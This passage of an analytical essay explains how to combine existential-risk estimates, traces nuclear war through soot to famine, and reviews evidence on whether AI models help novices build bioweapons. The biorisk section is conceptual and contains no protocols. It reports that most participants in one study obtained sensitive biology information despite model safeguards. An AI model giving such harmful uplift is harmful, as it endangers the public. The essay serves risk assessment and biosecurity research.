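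Great-power war shows how a common cause can lead to double counting. Ord estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. A tenth of his one-in-six total is about 1.7 percentage points, seventeen times his entry for nuclear war. Most of that must therefore already be included in his entries for other dangers that such a war would make more likely, so adding a separate 1.7% for great-power war would count most of it twice.

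### Multiplying along a chain

There is an exact version of the formula that doesn't assume independence. It uses conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that another has happened:

chance of escaping all = chance of escaping the first × chance of escaping the second, given escape from the first × …

In the common-cause example, humanity escapes the first danger with probability 95%. Escaping it is slight evidence that the common cause is absent, so the chance of the second danger falls from 5% to 4.7%. Continuing this way through all five dangers gives a 79.5% chance of escaping them all, which matches the 20.5% chance that at least one occurs.

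People often multiply in this way but use overall probabilities where they need conditional ones. To find the chance that two particular dangers both strike in the common-cause example, they would multiply 5% by 5% and get 0.25%. But if the first has struck, the common cause must be present, so the second has a 10% chance. The right answer is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, twice as high. The error grows with more steps, reaching a factor of sixteen for all five dangers. Carlsmith's estimate for AI, described earlier, avoids this mistake because he estimated each step on the assumption that the previous steps had happened. Replacing one of his numbers with a figure from another source would reintroduce the mistake unless that source had made the same assumption.

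### Removing one danger at a time

An appendix to *The Precipice* describes some surprising results of combining risks. For example, removing one danger helps less when other large dangers remain, because another disaster may destroy people even if they prevent the first.

If two independent dangers, A and B, have a 20% and a 50% chance of occurring, the total chance that at least one occurs is 60%. Removing A first lowers the total by 10 percentage points, to 50%. Removing B first lowers the total to 20%, and removing A then lowers it by 20 points, to zero. The apparent benefit of removing A is twice as large in the second case, although A itself hasn't changed. For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask what share of the 60% belongs to A without saying what happens to B.

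Each success in dealing with a danger makes the next one more valuable, so a person who expects humanity to deal with one danger has more reason to work on another. This weakens a common argument for giving up, which is that there is no point in dealing with one danger when another will probably kill everyone. The first success does help less than it seems to, but it also increases the value of later ones.

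Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give a more extreme case, in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). To test whether people see this, the researchers' first experiment had 783 Americans divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, to minimise the chance that any of them happened. The participants correctly gave more to projects where money would reduce the risk most, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. In later experiments, instructions that emphasised the chances of survival did not correct this.

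The survival chances in those tasks ran from 1% to 99%, so some of the imaginary dangers were far worse than anything in the published estimates. The effect nearly disappears when the dangers are smaller, as Ord also notes. On his figures, removing engineered pandemics would lower the total by 2.8 points if the danger from AI remained and by 3.1 points if it were already gone. With the highest figures in the starting set, 12% for AI and 10% for nuclear war, taking one percentage point off the AI risk is worth only about 2% more than taking one point off the risk of war. An assessor who accepts estimates of this size can mostly ignore the order of removal, but it matters to one who thinks AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity.

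### How far one estimate moves the total

If the dangers are independent and all of Ord's entries except the one for AI stay as they are:

total = 8.7% + 0.913 × AI estimate

The table applies this to five estimates for AI. The first is the figure that Aird's database lists for Fodor, who wrote *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020). The third and fifth rows come from Ord's statement that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

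| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 36.1% | 39.0% |

If the AI estimate could be off by a factor of three, as Ord says, that alone could put the total anywhere from 12% to 36%. Considering every possible assumption about how the dangers depend on one another gives a much narrower range, from 10% to 19%. Time spent improving the AI estimate is therefore probably more useful than the same time spent on correlations when estimating the chance of at least one existential catastrophe.

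Aird thought that even a factor of three was surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and that uncertainty about the order of magnitude might still be appropriate. He was also unsure what the AI entry covers. It certainly includes systems that seize control, but Ord may or may not have included people who use AI to take power, or a gradual shift to a world that AI systems run for inhuman ends. If Ord left these out and they pose serious risks, his total is too low.

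Errors in the separate estimates can cancel out in the total when there are many estimates of similar size and their errors are unrelated. Here one estimate supplies more than half the total, and the errors are probably related, since people who give high figures for one danger tend to give high figures for the rest. If all of Ord's entries were three times too high, the independent total would be 6%, and if they were all three times too low, it would be 47%. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four volunteers, calls his mathematics of combined risks very solid but rightly treats the expert judgements that went into it as a separate question. It doubts those judgements and finds no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

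Small estimates need less care because errors in them barely change the total. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argue in *Probing the improbable* that nobody can be sure enough of a model to trust a tiny probability. That objection may well apply to the estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, but even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, the total would rise only from 17.8% to 18.7%.

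In contrast, no single danger dominates the starting set of estimates for global catastrophe by 2100. If the dangers are independent, the low ends of the ranges give a total of 7.8% and the high ends give 29.5%. Allowing for any kind of dependence widens this range to between 4% and 33%. Raising one estimate to its high end while keeping the others at their low ends raises the total from 7.8% to 17.2% for AI, 16.2% for engineered pathogens and 13.6% for nuclear war, so an assessor has to work on all three.

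If the dangers are independent, the chance of two or more of these catastrophes by 2100 is between 0.2% and 3.4%. These figures are much less reliable than the totals, because a common cause can change them far more. In the example with five dangers, a common cause lowered the chance of at least one catastrophe by about a tenth but raised the chance of two or more by four fifths, even though no danger caused another.

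## Tracing how war leads to famine and disease

Famine after a nuclear war could kill people in countries where no bomb fell. Burning cities would give off soot, the black carbon in smoke. If enough of it reached the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it would block sunlight for years, cooling the land and causing harvests to fail. Countries that still had food might stop exporting it. Scientists named the predicted cooling "nuclear winter" in the early 1980s and have argued about the idea ever since.

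In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee of scientists reviewed the whole sequence at the request of the US Congress. The committee ran no models of its own and gave no probabilities, but it set out what is uncertain at each step:

| Step | Main uncertain quantity |
|---|---|
| Bombs start fires | How many weapons hit cities, and how much of each city burns |
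| Fires make soot | How much soot each kilogram of burning material gives off |
| Soot reaches the stratosphere | How high the smoke rises, and how much of it rain washes out on the way |
| Sunlight falls and the land cools | The size and make-up of the particles, which affect how much light they block and for how long |
| Harvests fail | How crops respond to sudden cold, which scientists have studied far less than gradual warming |
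| Trade stops | Whether governments ban food exports |
| People starve | How countries share what food they have, and what else people can eat |

The National Academies consider the climate step fairly well understood. Knowledge is weakest about how many weapons people would use, how cities would burn, and how governments and markets would react.

### From soot to hunger

In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University published a study of how soot in the stratosphere would affect food supplies. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and put the resulting changes in light, temperature and rain into models of the main crops and ocean fisheries. Then they added up the calories each country would have in the second year after the war, assuming that people had eaten all stored food in the first year and that international food trade had stopped.

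| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two | Share of world population without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
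| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, in which bombs also fall on China. The shares are based on the team's 2010 population figure of 6.7 billion. The table assumes that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country gives as many people as it can enough food to live on and gives the rest none.

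In the smallest case, cropland cools by up to 1.5°C and the main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, which would be the largest drop since UN records began in 1961. In the largest case, cropland cools by almost 15°C and about 90% of crop calories are lost within three or four years. Countries far from the fighting can suffer more than those that took part. With 47 million tonnes of soot and no change in how people use livestock, India loses 22% of its food calories and China loses 84%, because China's farmland lies further north.

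Even the largest war in the table kills only about 5% of humanity directly, below the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. Fallout and the collapse of hospitals and power supplies would add to the toll, but on these figures hunger is mostly what would make a nuclear war a global catastrophe. If starvation deaths rise in a straight line between the first two rows, a tenth of humanity would starve at about 12 million tonnes of soot.

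Much of the hunger depends on the assumption about trade. The team calculated that if countries had lived only on their own produce in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, they could have fed 94.8% of the world's people. That leaves about 350 million people without food, more than the 255 million in the smallest soot case. The soot figure is lower because it assumes people eat some of the animals' grain. If the world shared its food evenly, everyone could eat normally in the 5-million-tonne case without using any animal feed. If people also ate all the feed and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With 150 million tonnes, there would be too little food however it was shared. Government decisions about trade therefore matter much more after a regional war than after an all-out one.

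The calculation leaves out things that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, stronger ultraviolet light and radioactive contamination. It also leaves out things that would ease it, such as the lower demand for food after wartime deaths and farmers' ability to change what they grow. Simulations at Pennsylvania State University in 2025 suggested that faster-maturing maize could raise output by about 10% compared with no adaptation. That would help after a small war, if someone had stored the seed, but it could not replace most of a lost harvest.

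Emergency foods might do more, since seaweed tolerates dim light and factories could make sugar from wood fibre or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The Rutgers team thought such foods could save lives if the production systems were already running, but doubted that anyone could build enough of them by the second year. Estimates of deaths therefore depend on how people prepare before a war as well as on the war's size.

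### How much soot would rise

The table begins with soot already in the stratosphere, and the fiercest dispute is about whether it would get there. The National Academies use a formula from research on wildfires, which amounts to this:

soot produced = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

The Hiroshima firestorm, which covered 11.65 square kilometres, provides a rough check. One estimate puts the fuel there at 39 kilograms per square metre. If all of it burned and gave off 20 grams of soot per kilogram, the fire produced about 9,000 tonnes of soot, and a hundred such fires would produce 0.9 million tonnes. To produce 5 million tonnes, a hundred bombs of similar size would have to hit places with five or six times as much fuel.

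That is possible, because many cities are now far denser. University researchers have assumed 11 tonnes of fuel per person, which at 20,000 people per square kilometre gives 220 kilograms per square metre. But the 11-tonne figure started as an average for rich countries, and a survey of Washington, D.C. found 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes per person in different parts of the city.

The figure of 20 grams of soot per kilogram comes from the university researchers whose 2019 study supplied the table's four middle rows. According to the National Academies, it is more than 2.6 times the average for burning buildings and about 40 times the average for forest fires. Burning oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill gave off 39 to 53 grams per kilogram, so a city full of fuel and plastics might come closer to 20 than an ordinary house fire does. If the average for buildings is right, 47 million tonnes of soot falls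 to 18 million, and the number of people without food falls from 2.5 billion to about 1 billion. The same correction would cut 150 million tonnes to 58 million, still more than in the worst regional war in the table.

Soot also has to rise high enough, since rain clears most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air inwards, can send smoke very high. The usual conditions for one are at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half of the buildings burning at once, light wind and a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres. Hamburg, where bombing started a firestorm in 1943, had about 156 kilograms of fuel per square metre. An older survey of American cities found averages of 14 to 21. Nagasaki's fire covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less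 to burn. Many climate studies assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the National Academies consider unlikely.

Soot from a less intense fire might still reach the stratosphere, because black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot with it. The National Academies report that smoke from the Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. This shows that soot can rise this way, but the recent fires in Canada and Australia each put at most 0.02 million tonnes of it into the stratosphere, 250 times less than the smallest amount in the table.

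A team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated both the fire and the rising smoke. They assumed that all the carbon in the fuel turned into soot, which is a huge exaggeration, and their worst case still produced only 3.7 million tonnes of soot from a hundred cities. The National Academies say the effect on the climate would have been negligible with realistic soot production. Critics doubt the model because Hamburg's plume rose to between 9 and 12 kilometres, yet the model lifted only about 6% of the soot into the stratosphere even with more than four times as much fuel as Hamburg had. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that weak fires barely affected the climate but intense ones could have large effects.

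Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains the dispute partly by who employs the scientists. University researchers have mostly predicted severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. In his view, the laboratories benefit from a military strategy that keeps open the option of striking first, and that option is far less attractive if the smoke would starve the attacker too. This is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it isn't evidence about how much soot a burning city produces. The university researchers have had political aims as well. Carl Sagan, who helped to introduce the idea of nuclear winter, used it to argue against a first strike. Ross's strongest complaint is that the laboratories, which have far more money and computing power, do not work with the university teams to settle the disagreement. A United Nations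 panel is expected to publish its own assessment in 2027.

The assumed numbers of weapons are also high. The largest war that the National Academies propose for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the last row, and not all of them would hit cities. The 500 weapons in the 47-million-tonne case are probably more than India and Pakistan own together. The university estimates are best read as what could happen if attackers aimed at dense city centres and nearly all of those centres burned fiercely. They are probably too high as central estimates, but the Los Alamos result is too narrow to justify dismissing the possibility of famine after a war between Russia and the United States.

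### One branch with numbers

Suppose an assessor wants the chance that a nuclear war starves at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Each of these invented estimates assumes that everything above it has happened:

- Nuclear war breaks out by 2100: 20%
- At least 250 weapons explode on cities: 30%
- At least 12 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere: 50%
- Harvests fall about as far as the crop models predict: 80%
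- Trade stops and other foods fall short, so that a tenth of humanity starves: 50%

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 1.2%

An assessor who trusts the Los Alamos simulations might change the soot estimate to 5%, which lowers the answer to 0.12%. One who trusts the university researchers might change it to 90%, which raises the answer to about 2.2%. The answers differ eighteenfold, though the assessors disagree only about the soot estimate.

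They probably shouldn't agree about everything else, though. Someone who thinks cities produce little soot should expect that a war producing more than 12 million tonnes would exceed that amount only slightly, leaving more food to share. Lowering the last estimate from 50% to 30% for this reason reduces the sceptic's answer to about 0.07%.

The branch can also be used to check the starting set's figures for nuclear war, which range from 4% to 10%. Even if the soot were certain, the branch's estimates would give only 2.4%. Anyone who accepts both the 4% and the other steps must believe either that a large nuclear war is more likely than 6%, the product of the first two estimates, or that such a war could kill a tenth of humanity in some other way, for example by destroying the industries and ports that supply distant countries. When risks are counted by first cause, the branch's 1.2% is already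 part of the entry for nuclear war.

### War, hunger and disease from 1914 to 1923

Famine and epidemics accompanied the First World War, which killed about 10 million soldiers. Britain's navy cut Germany off from imported food and fertiliser, and the German government made the shortage worse by sending farm workers and horses to the front and using nitrates for explosives instead of fertiliser. German officials blamed the blockade for about 760,000 civilian deaths, while some later historians have put the number closer to half a million. Without the war there would have been no blockade and no such hunger, so the war caused these deaths however one divides the blame between the two governments.

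Influenza is harder to classify. The pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, though estimates run from 17 million to 100 million. As far as anyone knows, the war did not create the virus, and influenza pandemics also began in 1889, 1957 and 1968 without a world war. But crowded camps and troopships helped the virus spread, and wartime censors kept early news of it out of the papers. India probably lost more people than any other country, although the main fronts were thousands of kilometres away. Its monsoon also failed in 1918, by coincidence, and the drought struck people already paying high wartime prices for grain.

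Typhus, which body lice carry, depended much more directly on the fighting. Between 1918 and 1922, it killed up to 3 million people in Russia, as civil war filled trains and stations with soldiers and refugees. Soldiers on the Western Front had lice too, but no typhus epidemic. Their armies' medical services still worked and could delouse them, whereas Russia's had largely broken down.

The Russian famine of 1921 to 1922 killed about 5 million people after drought ruined harvests along the Volga. Drought had struck the same region in 1891, and the famine that followed killed around 400,000. The droughts were not identical, but the comparison suggests that bad weather alone explains only a small part of the later toll. By 1921, seven years of war had taken men and horses from the farms, and the Bolshevik government had seized so much grain that peasants sowed less. Foreign aid limited the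 deaths, with the American Relief Administration feeding more than 10 million people a day at its peak in 1922.

If the war's toll includes military deaths and deaths from the blockade, typhus and the Russian famine, it comes to about 18 million, or 1% of the 1.8 billion people then alive. Adding all the influenza deaths raises it to about 68 million, or nearly 4%. The true toll lies somewhere in between, depending almost entirely on how much the war worsened a pandemic that might have come anyway. The episode is good evidence that a long war makes famine and typhus more likely. It is much weaker evidence that war makes a new pandemic virus more likely to appear, though war may well make one deadlier once it has appeared.

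### How present wars cause hunger

Conventional wars cause much of the world's severe hunger. In 2024, UN agencies and their partners counted about 295 million people in 53 countries and territories who urgently lacked food. Conflict was the main cause in 20 of those places, where about 140 million of these people lived. In the others, extreme weather or economic trouble mattered more. These are counts of people in need, most of whom survive.

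In Sudan, where civil war began in April 2023, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, besieged the city of El Fasher for well over a year before capturing it in October 2025. International food monitors confirmed famine in the nearby Zamzam camp in August 2024 and in El Fasher in November 2025. They confirm famine only when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, about a third of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two in every 10,000 people die each day from hunger or disease. The war has also driven around 12 million people from their homes. Farmers who flee before planting lose the next harvest as well as the food they leave behind, so hunger can continue after the fighting that drove them out has ended.

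The monitors confirmed famine in and around Gaza City in August 2025, after Israeli restrictions kept out most food during the war with Hamas. In December, two months after a ceasefire let in more supplies, they found no famine anywhere in Gaza. The famine ended too quickly for drought to explain it, so Gaza is unusually clear evidence that people can cause a famine by controlling what crosses a border.

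War can bring disease as well as hunger. In Yemen, fighting damaged water and sewage systems, and doctors had recorded about a million suspected cases of cholera by the end of 2017. Malnourished people are more likely to die from infections, so it is often impossible to say whether hunger or disease killed someone, but counting by first cause attributes the death to the war in either case.

The war in Ukraine spread hunger much further by raising food prices. Russia and Ukraine had supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and Russia was also a leading exporter of fertiliser. After Russia's invasion in February 2022 closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports, the UN's index of world food prices reached a record in March. But prices had been climbing for more than a year before the invasion, as energy costs rose and harvests failed elsewhere, so the war caused only part of the increase.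 In July 2022, the two countries agreed to let grain ships through, and ships carried about 33 million tonnes under the agreement before Russia withdrew a year later. Ukraine then opened its own route along the coast. The index had already fallen below its pre-invasion level by the end of 2022, although food stayed expensive in many poor countries whose currencies had lost value.

Fertiliser shortages affect food supplies more slowly. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and when gas prices soared in 2022, some European plants cut production. When farmers use less fertiliser, the next harvest is smaller, but by then grain prices may already have begun to fall.

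The events of 2022 also provide some of the best recent evidence of what governments do when food runs short. India banned most wheat exports and Indonesia briefly banned palm oil exports, but most trade continued, so the complete halt that the Rutgers team assumed is not inevitable. However, the 2022 shortage involved supplies from two large exporters, and harvests elsewhere were mostly intact. Even the smallest soot case would reduce harvests in many countries for several years, giving far more governments a reason to keep their food at home. A war without nuclear weapons would probably have to stop exports from several major producers for more than one harvest to starve a tenth of humanity.

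## Tracing how AI changes the dangers of genetic engineering

Governments fight wars, but a small group, perhaps even one person, could start an engineered epidemic. How likely that is depends on how many people could make and release a dangerous pathogen, and on how many of them would want to. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could greatly increase the number of people capable of doing it, even if nobody's intentions change.

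### Skill and intent

Hardly anyone so far has had both the skill and the wish to kill on a vast scale. Amodei suspects that people who have one are less likely to have the other. Someone who can make a virus probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a steady temperament, and so a lot to lose. The sort of loner who attacks a school seldom has the patience to learn virology. There are exceptions. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists as well as the wish to kill, but the anthrax its members sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain and harmed nobody. In 1995 they used nerve gas and killed 14 people. None of these attackers used a disease that spreads from person to person.

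Amodei's fear is that AI will supply the skill to people who already have the wish. A simple formula shows why this could matter more than a count of newly skilled people suggests:

attempts per year = people able to do it × share of them who try in a year

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 30,000 people are able and that one in ten million of them tries each year. That makes 0.003 attempts a year, or about one every three centuries. Now suppose AI gives the ability to another 300,000 people, who are ten times as likely to try because they never needed years of training. They add 0.3 attempts a year, so the number of attempts grows about a hundredfold while the number of able people grows elevenfold.

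The answer depends heavily on the share who try, and there is almost no data on that. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that unskilled attackers may not choose disease, because it could infect them too, is hard to aim at particular victims, and would take months of work to make. He replies that motives change, that organised terrorists can be very patient, and that one attacker would be enough. Even so, he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible.

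### From the wish to an epidemic

Someone who wants to start an epidemic still needs to know what to do, have the laboratory skill to do it, obtain the materials, and make the disease spread. AI can help most with knowledge, because a model can explain, plan and correct mistakes in conversation. It can coach a beginner in laboratory work but can't do the work for them, except where the laboratory is automated. It helps less with obtaining materials, although design software might produce DNA sequences that suppliers fail to recognise as dangerous. It could help someone plan a release, and it might one day help experts design a pathogen that spreads better. No one knows how AI will affect whether people want to start an epidemic.

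Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with one or two of these links barely matters, because an attacker has to get through all of them. If there are seven links and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each, the overall chance of success is less than 1%, and perfect help with one link only doubles it.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AI helps with only a few steps and that the attacker gets one try at each. If AI raised the chance of success at all seven steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing them all would more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.8%. Without AI, an attacker who had three tries at each step would complete all seven 39% of the time. That figure is too high for a beginner, since a person who fails for lack of skill will probably fail again. Even so, an assessor has to consider how long an attacker could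 keep trying, as well as how hard each step is.

### What beginners managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a randomized trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of summer 2025, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Nobody taught the participants techniques, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

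Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, the easiest core task, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%. They also got further on average, and more people succeeded with AI than without it at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

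Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with success this rare would have detected it only 36% of the time. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also covered only part of the process, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project.

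People still disagree about why AI helped so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, also blame bad advice. They work with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. With colleagues at RAND, they reread the participants' notebooks and conversations from one task, which involved choosing the right pieces of DNA and then joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having asked for the right materials, but many had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

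The 41% probably overstates how well beginners in general would do, because the participants who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. It covers only the group with AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI helped. But it suggests that some failures came from the models' advice rather than the participants' lack of manual skill, and models improve faster than manual skill does. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Nobody has yet published a second trial testing whether better advice leads to more finished viruses, although Active Site planned one for late 2026.

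A companion essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), separates basic skills, which people can learn in days or months, from the judgement needed to diagnose a failure that no manual describes, which takes years to develop. It treats only this judgement as a serious barrier. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive, a task the organisers had expected to be difficult for beginners. But very few people in either group finished everything, which suggests that eight weeks of basic practice is not enough.

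### Tests against virologists

The models look far stronger on written questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about identifying and fixing problems in experiments. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities in early 2025, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores of 22% for experts and 55% to 61% for the latest models in spring 2026. The experts had at most half an hour for each question and could not consult colleagues, so virologists at work would probably do better than 22%.

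In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on biology tasks done on a computer instead of in a laboratory. They used accuracy to measure "uplift", which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Yet the models often did better alone than when a beginner was using them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

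AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, are also strong at well-defined work. On the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combine biology and programming, leading models match or exceed experts, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. Agents are weaker at judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave them the records of 20 real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. A one-sentence hint, which an expert can supply but a beginner usually can't, often showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it.

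AI companies have become more cautious. In 2025 Anthropic applied its "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 and then to later models, including Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the start of 2026. OpenAI and Google also tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that a model might help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making one.

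These classifications mean only that the companies could not rule out the danger. Amodei also says that models may be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the nearest published figures, which are 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. They come from a trial in which people wrote plans and graders scored them. A plan with 2.5 times the score doesn't have 2.5 times the chance of working, because one serious mistake can ruin it. When Anthropic later tested Mythos, a stronger model, biologists with doctorates wrote better protocols faster with its help, but every protocol still contained an error that would have made it fail.

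These findings are compatible because the tests measured different things. A model can answer virology questions better than a virologist, while a beginner using it fails to ask the right question, doesn't notice a wrong answer, or contaminates the cells. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that a user who needs the model's help won't know when its advice is bad. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests for the same reason that people with some university biology may gain more than beginners. If so, the trial's results for beginners are a poor basis for estimating the worst case. A company that has to decide before the evidence is complete can reasonably take precautions even though the only large trial found no significant effect.

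The measured effect of an AI model also depends on what it is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a trial of whether the developer's new model helped beginners plan a bioweapon more than Kimi K3, a model that was already available. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result. Such a comparison suits a company deciding whether to release one more model, but it can hide a gradual increase in how much AI helps. If each of five releases helps 1.3 times as much as the one before, no single increase looks alarming, yet the fifth release helps 3.7 times as much as the model people had at the start. Assessing the combined danger therefore requires a comparison with people who use no AI at all.

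### Putting numbers on an epidemic

To estimate the risk such findings imply, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause, by accident or attack, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, the median was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

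*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, uses past cases and expert opinion to model the risk from attackers who act alone. It estimates a 0.15% yearly chance that such an attacker causes an epidemic, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled another tenth of people with science and engineering degrees both to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and to plan an attack.

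The table converts the yearly figures with the formula for a constant annual chance.

| Source and condition | Chance per year | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, baseline | 0.3% | 6% |
| The same, if AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 26% |
| The same, if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 22% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% | 8% |
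| GovAI, lone attackers, baseline | 0.15% | 3% |
| The same, with the added skill and planning | 1.0% | 18% |

AI and the defences against it will both change over two decades, so the last column is useful mainly for showing how much a yearly chance of 1% or so adds up to. The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, since both apply to the influenza scenario. Comparing it with the 1.5% would exaggerate the safeguards' effect. Within the influenza scenario, the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

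The experts mostly expected AI to match the top virologists on the written test after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecast for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group about a slightly broader event, which also counted a trillion dollars of damage, the median forecast was still 0.3%. Either the new group disagreed with the old one, or people found the test result less frightening once it happened than when they had imagined it. The test also turned out to be a poor guide to what beginners could do in a laboratory, which is a good reason not to raise the estimate all the way to 1.5%.

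That later group predicted the results of the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median guesses of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, and virologists' guesses were the furthest off. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that AI made success five times as likely. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore slightly more than double their original 0.3% estimate, presumably because they think the need for intent, materials and spread would still stop most attempts. A reasonable range for now is 0.2% to 1.5% a year, or 4% to 26% over 20 years, and the next laboratory trial should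 narrow it more than another written test would.

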